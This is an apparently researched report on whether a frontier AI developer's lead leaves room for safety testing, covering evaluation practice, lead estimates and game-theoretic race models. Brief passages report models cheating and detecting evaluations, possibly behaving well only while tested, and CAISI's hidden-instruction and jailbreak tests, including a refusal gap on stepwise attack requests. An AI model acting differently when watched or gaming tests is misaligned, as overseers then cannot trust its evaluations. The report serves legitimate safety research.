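# Does a lead in frontier AI give a developer more room for safety testing, and what happens when the lead is lost?

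## What a lead is and why it might allow more safety testing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind. A developer's lead is the time, usually counted in months, that its closest competitor would need to match its current capability.

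A common view is that a lead helps safety because a company that is well ahead can hold a model back for testing and still release it first. A company with a rival two weeks behind doesn't have time to do this, or believes it doesn't. Spending a lead means using the time for safety work and accepting that rivals will catch up meanwhile.

### What safety testing takes

Safety testing means measuring a model's dangerous abilities and its tendency to misbehave, and attacking its safeguards, before the developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes several kinds of test. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. To measure ability, CAISI gave the model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript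 engine and scored how far it got towards a working attack on each. To see whether outsiders could turn the model against its user, CAISI hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It also tested the safeguards with 30 openly malicious hacking requests and a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that presented a request for attack code as a series of technical steps. Testers who had time only for the malicious requests would have overestimated how often it refuses to help with attacks.

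A tendency to misbehave is harder to measure, because testers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models now cheat more and are learning to detect when they are being evaluated.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a single capability evaluation that takes a practised team at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access to the model, try it on a small practice set and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six runs on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. The computing should take a day, but the infrastructure breaks and staff have to restart runs. Several people must then check suspicious runs for cheating.

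Safety testing also costs money. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 41 would cost two to four million dollars. Outside testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so the number of tests they can run depends directly on how many days they have. Some of them now get days before a release instead of the weeks they used to get.

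### What a developer can delay

A developer can delay a model's training, internal use, or release to allow time for testing, and these delays have very different downsides.

Delaying, restricting or withholding a release costs revenue but need not reduce a developer's technical lead, because the developer can go on using the model for its own programming and research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public less than two weeks later, on 13 October. Anthropic had earlier given its Claude Mythos model to selected users only. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

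Withholding a model from its own staff slows a developer more than withholding it from the public. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, Anthropic would make about half as much progress in a month without the models.

Each day that a developer halts training reduces its lead. A halt is also the only one of these delays that guards against harm during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable and misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests.

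### The argument and what would test it

Put as an argument, the claim that a lead allows more safety testing has four premises:

1. Better testing takes time.
2. Delay costs a developer less when no rival will pass it in the meantime.
3. The developer knows roughly how far ahead it is.
4. The developer chooses to use the time for safety.

The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met. A company can have a six-month lead, be quite sure of it, and still use the time to get further ahead rather than to do more safety testing.

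It seems obvious that better testing takes time, and METR's one to two weeks support this. It would be further support if testers had found serious faults only in their fourth week of work. But more time doesn't always improve testing. If every model scores 95% on a benchmark, running the same benchmark for longer adds almost nothing, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well throughout the test, however long it is. In its assessment of Model 2, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In such cases, extra time helps only if somebody uses it to build new tests.

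The premise about cost is only that a developer loses less by delaying a release when it has a lead. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses three months of sales whether or not a rival overtakes it. A lead spares it the further loss of customers who switch when a rival does overtake it, and perhaps of staff and investors who follow them. The best evidence would come from the same company delaying once with a rival close behind and once without. If it lost as much the second time as the first, that would count against the premise.

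We can judge whether developers know how large their lead is by how well independent measurements agree and how often a rival's release surprises the leader. Repeated surprises would be strong evidence that developers don't know.

It is hardest to observe whether a company chooses to use the extra time for safety. A company may hold a model back because it is short of chips or the product is not ready, and describe the delay as caution. Schedules or internal documents showing that managers allowed extra weeks for specific tests would be good evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the same company had tested for less time when its lead was smaller. If a clear leader tested no longer than its competitors, that would suggest it was not using its lead for safety.

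### How to measure a lead

Analysts estimate a lead by comparing models' test scores and then their release dates. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI does something similar with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ, and equals 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Analysts fit all the θs and δs to the results at once and rescale the capabilities into points.

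CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and gave it 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4's. V4 matched GPT-5, an American model then about eight months old, which puts the gap at about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 matched models only two months old, which implies a gap of two months. Eight months is the better estimate because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of them are not public, which makes those hard for a developer to train on.

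Releases also come in jumps, so a follower's score rarely matches that of an older frontier model exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three ways to estimate the gap. Counting from the frontier model just above the follower's score makes the gap too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. The third way is to fit smooth lines to the leader's and follower's scores and compare the lines. The choice of method often makes little difference. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), so it was six or seven months behind.

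Unreleased models are a worse problem because public rankings leave them out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) used METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models and found that two of them, including Model 2, were about 1.7 points above public models of the same date, or roughly three weeks of progress. This is one person's reading of a chart, and three weeks is a small gap. But each developer can see only its own unreleased models, so Anthropic may know that its internal models are three weeks ahead of its public ones without knowing whether OpenAI's are five weeks ahead.

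### The gaps in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored a record 174 on the general index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 in October. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that an average gap of eight points corresponded to about four months, which gives a rough conversion of two points a month. At that rate, OpenAI was about two and a half months behind Anthropic in early November, and Google was about four months behind. If progress has sped up since then, these gaps represent less time.

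These leads are fragile. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first at 169 on 23 October, so Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI came from one release, and another could remove it. Small differences on the index are also uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model that tied with it.

The lead over China is longer, and estimates of it depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind is consistent with that. Two months later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

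Other measures show hardly any gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, though this figure can't be converted into months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took that as the end of a supposed six-to-twelve-month advantage. But a later evaluation by the British and American institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), places the model's hacking ability significantly below that of the latest frontier models. A model can be excellent at building web pages and still be months behind in hacking, which matters more for safety testing.

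The best single estimate of the American lead over China in the autumn of 2026 is probably six or seven months. The lead may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, citing chip limits and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The nearest Chinese rival also keeps changing, from DeepSeek in April to Z.ai in June and Moonshot in July. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three American ones.

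If Anthropic or OpenAI delays alone, the other company limits how long it can wait. The lead over Chinese developers becomes the limit only if the American companies slow down together, which the industry in 2026 calls pacing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is the gap during a slowdown, and today's gap may be a poor guide to that. Part of China's progress is homegrown, and part comes from American models and smuggled chips. Chinese developers would have less to copy if the American companies stopped, so a seven-month gap might last a good deal longer than seven months.

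### What three months amounts to

One way to gauge the size of a lead is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. On that trend, a rival m months behind a 27-hour model has a horizon of 27 × 2^(−m/3.6) hours, which is about 15 hours for a three-month gap and about seven hours for a seven-month gap. A two-week evaluation would use up roughly a sixth of a three-month lead.

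The ratio between the leader's and the follower's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would raise the rival's horizon only from 15 hours to 16 or 17. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10% under every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how one estimates how long the tasks take humans, so the leader's could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

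The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and checkable answers, and the human times are for someone new to the project, so the hours don't measure work in general. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, at 80% reliability. The models are even weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

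The horizon also doesn't measure how a model behaves, how good its safeguards are, or when its abilities become dangerous. The value of a lead depends heavily on that last point. If a dangerous ability appears when models can handle ten-hour tasks, the leader at 27 hours and the rival at 15 both have it already, and a delay by the leader doesn't keep it from anyone. If it appears at 20 hours, only the leader has it, and on METR's trend the rival will take about six weeks to reach it.

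## A mathematical model of the race: lead size, hostility and caution

How much caution a lead allows depends on how far behind the nearest rival is and what that rival would do to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) include both factors in a game-theoretic model of a race to build the first powerful AI. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

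### How the model works

Each team starts with a fixed capability c, which represents its skill and resources. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice of s. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms every team equally. A winner that chose s = 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk of disaster.

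A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival succeeding safely. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

### How careful the leader can be

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and let the lead, Δ, be the difference between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.

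Suppose the follower goes just below that level. It wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it goes up to this limit:

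s = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches the result in the paper, where the top team's safety is Δ/e if that is below 1, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so the leader chooses a caution level of 0.5. To win, the follower would have to drop its own caution below 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with caution just under 0.4, for a payoff of just under 0.4. Losing would be worth only 0.36, so the follower would cut its precautions and win.

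The same two teams could also settle at lower safety levels, such as 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, and neither would gain by changing its level alone. But this outcome holds only if chance plays no part in the race. Otherwise the follower could win by accident at 0.1, which would leave it worse off than losing, so it would take more care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance to the model and find a single equilibrium. As the role of chance shrinks to zero, the leader's safety level approaches min(1, Δ/e).

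### What a lead is worth against different rivals

The leader's safety level for three sizes of lead and three degrees of enmity is:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% against the most hostile rival (enmity e = 1), 50% when e is 0.4 and zero when e is 0.2. Each extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.1/e to the leader's safety until the lead equals e, after which a larger lead adds no more safety. Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

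These leads are measured in units of safety. A lead of 0.2 means the follower would have to give up a fifth of the full range of precautions to catch up. To convert this into months, we would need to know how long full precautions take. If they took six months (a number invented for this example), a three-month lead would be 0.5. That lead would be enough for full precautions against a rival with enmity of 0.5 or less, and for half of them against a rival with enmity of 1.

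Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in the derivation. Even a leader that feels kindly towards the follower has to cut precautions if the follower can't bear to lose. The leader's best way to gain room for caution may therefore be to make its victory less threatening to the follower. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

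Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. One is an existing rivalry. The US government accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, and presumably wouldn't have accepted them in a race with Britain. The other is the size of the prize. States developing a new fighter jet have little reason to cut corners, even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. By the same logic, two AI companies on friendly terms could have high enmity if both believed the winner would take the whole market.

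Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. With two teams, raising enmity above 1 would not change the leader's safety any further, because the follower would already have dropped every precaution.

### More teams and better information

The leader's caution is limited by its lead over the second-placed team, which tends to shrink as more teams enter. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The average gap between the top two of n teams is then µ/(n + 1), a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. If µ and enmity are both 1, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

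In later models, too, adding competitors makes a race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) finds that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own.

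A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams (n = 2) and an enmity of 1 (e = 1), a leader with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5, whatever its rival's capability. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which is 0.8 when the follower is at 0.2 and only 0.1 when the follower is at 0.9.

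A leader that can't see its rival's capabilities can't use its lead to be more careful, but seeing a close rival makes it more reckless. Which effect is larger depends on the model's parameter values. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all teams' capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is never higher than in these two cases when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, though it is hard to see how a company could stay ignorant of its own. Frontier developers in 2026 are probably closest to the public case, except for their unreleased models.

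### How well the assumptions fit

In the model, the race ends when one team wins. AI competition hasn't worked that way so far. OpenAI kept selling models after Anthropic moved ahead in November 2026. Losing one round is much less harmful to a developer than losing for good, which should reduce hostility and leave more room for caution. But this effect depends on what developers believe. If they expect AI to speed up its own development so much that no one can catch the next leader, they have reason to act as if there were only one prize.

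In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. A real developer can change its level during a project, so an early lead doesn't guarantee caution later. For example, a developer can test carefully for two months, then cut the third month after seeing a rival's release.

Under the score c − s, every precaution reduces speed at the same rate. This describes a halt in training reasonably well but a restricted release poorly, since restricting a release may not slow technical progress at all. A developer needs a smaller lead to take precautions that slow it less. If precautions reduce speed only half as much, the score becomes c − s/2, and the same derivation gives a safety level of 2Δ/e, again up to 1. A lead of 0.2 over the most hostile rival (e = 1) would then allow safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

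Armstrong and colleagues also treat safety as something a team can simply choose to have, whereas extra testing time doesn't always buy it.

The model assumes that a team gains nothing from extra speed once it is sure of winning, so its only use for a spare lead is to be careful. This assumption does more than any other in the model to support the idea that a lead makes room for safety, but a real company can earn more by getting further ahead.

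### When luck affects who wins

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the winner partly a matter of luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 10, a team with a net advantage of 0.1 wins 73% of the time. When m is 1, it wins only 52% of the time, so cutting corners gains a team very little and both teams take more care. In the settings they examine, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive.

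Luck also changes the result about information. In a simulation with enmity 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, each team knows that a close rival might win anyway, so neither gains enough from dropping precautions.

In the public case, a larger lead still tends to go with more caution, and the simulated race is most dangerous when the teams are level. But the teams have to be able to see the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles at great speed. The United States was in fact well ahead, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

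In another version of the model, the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, and both teams choose less safety. Each team's precautions protect it from only part of the danger but slow it down just as much. This version is more realistic if the second-placed developer trains models nearly as dangerous as the leader's. A leader that delays would then reduce the danger from its own model but not from its rival's.

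### When teams choose again in every round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. In each round a team plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs money, and playing unsafe makes the team v times as fast. A team that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p. Some teams follow a conditional strategy: they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Teams imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

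In a race where the prize is close and worth far more than any income along the way, two safe teams that share a prize B after W rounds each earn B/(2W) a round. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)vB/(2W) a round. Both teams are therefore better off when both are safe than when both are unsafe if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

Teams may cut corners even when both would do better by being safe, because an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize and leaves the safe team almost nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs for each pairing. If a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, safe play earns more only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), where v is how many times faster a team becomes by cutting corners.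 If v is 1.5, that threshold is 78%, but both teams would do better by being safe once p is above 33%. Unsafe play therefore spreads when p is between 33% and 78%, even though it leaves both teams worse off.

The result changes when the prize takes many more rounds to reach. With a prize worth 10,000 and income of 4 a round, unsafe play dominates a race of 100 rounds when p is 60%. In a race of a million rounds, the safe and conditional strategies dominate instead, because steady income matters more than the prize.

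All the teams in the model start from the same position, so it doesn't test whether a larger initial lead brings more caution. A team gets ahead only by cutting corners. Han and colleagues add that the distance to the finish matters as well as the distance between the teams. A developer with a three-month lead has more reason to be careful if it expects the decisive breakthrough in ten years rather than next spring.

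Cimpeanu and colleagues find less unsafe play when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. This inequality is in how many competitors each team has, so the finding is little evidence about the effects of unequal capability.

### When the follower gambles

In Armstrong's model, the follower can use its technology only if it wins the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which either side can deploy at any time, and a lead can then make the race more dangerous.

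Two states start at one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. They can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. Before that, deploying brings some chance of winning and some chance of a disaster that hurts both states.

Suppose both states are at level two. Each can deploy the level-one version with, say, a 1% risk of disaster, because it has since learned how that version goes wrong. For a state still at level one, the same version is at the limit of its knowledge, and deploying it carries an 11% risk. If that state is desperate enough, it will deploy anyway, so catching up to level two would make it safer.

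Whether the follower is desperate enough to deploy at level one, before the technology is safe, depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that such a deployment settles the race. Under the conditions Stafford and colleagues examine, there is no risk when this product is very low, because both states wait for the safe version. At middling values, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the follower holds back until it has caught up. At high values, a gap is more dangerous, because the follower will deploy while still behind. The leader may also deploy earlier than it would like, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

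So a larger lead doesn't always mean more caution. A lead over a friendly or weak follower reduces the danger, and so does a lead large enough to make a hostile follower give up. The worst position is to be moderately ahead of a rival that is both hostile and capable. Stafford and colleagues compare such a rival to a runner who is far enough behind to need a shortcut but close enough for it to work.

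In the model, safety research can also backfire. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, the leader doesn't deploy its most powerful version if the risk of disaster is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both sides always deploy theirs. A leader that used its time to cut the risk from 21% to 16%, and shared the method, could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a concern with higher enmity, because both sides may already be deploying their most powerful versions.

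### When racing pays and progress is hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, and the risk never falls as that gap grows. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

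The outcome depends on a single number, the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms can't sustain pacing for good.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both possible.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

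In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm with a slight lead that slows down until its rival catches up can stay safe permanently if the rival then slows down too. If the rival will race regardless, the leader races at once, because that earns slightly more (0.3448 per unit of initial profit) than slowing down first and racing later (0.3396).

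Here a larger lead never makes a racing leader pause, and it can make a pausing leader race. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and both hold back only after that. A leader that pauses therefore gives up its whole lead before the follower holds back, and it loses more by giving up seven months than by giving up two. The exception is that when the hazard is in the highest range, a leader exactly at the safety threshold slows down however large its lead is.

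This is close to the opposite of Armstrong's result because a lead serves a different purpose in each model. Armstrong's leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm earns profits from its lead every day, and a pause uses up the lead. A company that sees its lead mainly as a source of income should behave more like Fudenberg and Koh's firm.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a lag L, the firm can race secretly during the lag and gain L(1 − g) on a rival that is still pacing. If g is one half and the lag is four months, the firm gets two months ahead before the rival notices. Low hazard rules out pacing whatever the lag. When racing and pacing are both possible and the risk also has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.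 When the hazard is in the highest range, pacing can survive any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal models. Armstrong and colleagues found that such openness can make a race more dangerous. In their model, a team chooses its level of precaution only once, and it has a reason to choose a lower level if it learns that a rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep changing speed, so a firm that would soon see its rival accelerate can hold back until then.

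## An experiment on whether people take more risks when they fall behind

Race models assume that each team works out which choice benefits it most and makes it. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online participants play a race for money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Before collecting data, they registered two hypotheses: that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. The findings about being ahead or behind, including the one in the title, come from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence because researchers who look at data in enough ways will find some patterns by chance.

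### How the race worked

Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more, in units worth 2p each:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players got 50 each.

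Playing Unsafe also raised the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. The risk applied only to the winner, or to both players if they tied, so a loser always kept the payments from each round.

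If both players always play Safe, each can expect 59 units. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and seven when it is 90%. In the two riskier versions, both players do much better if both play Safe, but each is strongly tempted to play Unsafe occasionally. A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and in a nine-round race it brings a risk of only 10% even in the riskiest version.

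### Higher risk made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on. In this sample, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Players' taste for risk, measured by which of six coin-flip gambles they picked, didn't predict their choices either.

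The researchers added the 10% version after seeing some of these results. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the riskier versions is barely significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) and not significant in the regressions. The three versions ran on different dates and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so part of the small difference may come from who took part.

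### The rival's last move and the player's position

The exploratory analysis uses logistic regression to estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice when the others stay the same. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b.

The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. For a player who was about level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

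The odds of an Unsafe choice fall by 26% for each step a player is ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. This result is the main statistical support for the paper's title, but it is fragile because it is significant only if the regression also controls for what the player did in the first round. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113).

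It also applies only when both players have just played Safe. If the player has just played Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient (p = 0.011), which makes it positive. Adding up the coefficients in the full regression gives the effect of a one-step lead in all four situations:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient per step ahead | Change in odds of playing Unsafe |
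|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

Being ahead was therefore associated with more caution only among players who had just played Safe, and only slightly if their rival had just played Unsafe. The two positive sums don't show leaders becoming more careful, but they are only weak evidence that a lead made anyone more reckless, because Fernández Domingos and Han don't report whether the sums differ significantly from zero.

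The simpler regressions estimate a single effect of position across all situations. The coefficient is +0.065 with the first-round control and +0.106 without it, and neither is significant at the 5% level. On average, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe, which does not fit well with the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The claim could still be true despite these results. Both players started level, so a player could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders were therefore more likely to be people inclined to play Unsafe, which could hide a real effect of being ahead making players more cautious. Controlling for the first round only partly solves this problem. A better test would give some players a head start at random.

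The evidence for copying is stronger, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. Some pairs may have settled into playing Unsafe together, in which case each player's moves would predict the other's without causing them. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the one for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so both narrowly miss significance.

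The rival's last move seems to have affected a leading player's choice more than the lead itself did. A player who has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when the two are level and both have just played Safe would have a 43% chance with a one-step lead. With the same lead, the chance would be 63% if the rival had just played Unsafe instead.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model like the one in *To regulate or not*, adding a fourth strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. When the model's players strongly favour the options with the highest payoffs, it predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, but people in the experiment chose Unsafe more than half the time at that risk. The model fits the data best when its players barely respond to payoffs. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model doesn't add support for the experiment's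 finding about position.

### How far the results apply to companies

A player who is one step ahead can play Safe for two rounds against a rival who plays Unsafe and still be level. This closely resembles a developer using up its lead on safety. But the players knew exactly how large their lead was, because the screen showed both players' progress, earnings, risk and last move. A developer knows only roughly how large its lead is. It can see when a rival releases a model but usually not which tests the rival skipped, so it may copy its rival less than these players did, or copy shortcuts that the rival never took.

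The prize was £2, and some people who would gamble with £2 would never gamble with a company. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had it, while an AI disaster would hurt many other people. This could make a company more careful than the players were, out of conscience or fear of regulators, or less careful, because most of the harm would fall on others.

The biggest difference between the experiment and AI development is probably that losers in the experiment faced no risk, while a trailing AI developer is still at risk if its own model is dangerous. A player too far behind to catch up earned 1.4 units more in each round by playing Unsafe. In the riskiest version, a player whose rival always played Unsafe would expect about 17 units from staying half a step behind, and only seven from matching the rival and tying.

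### What people do in other contests

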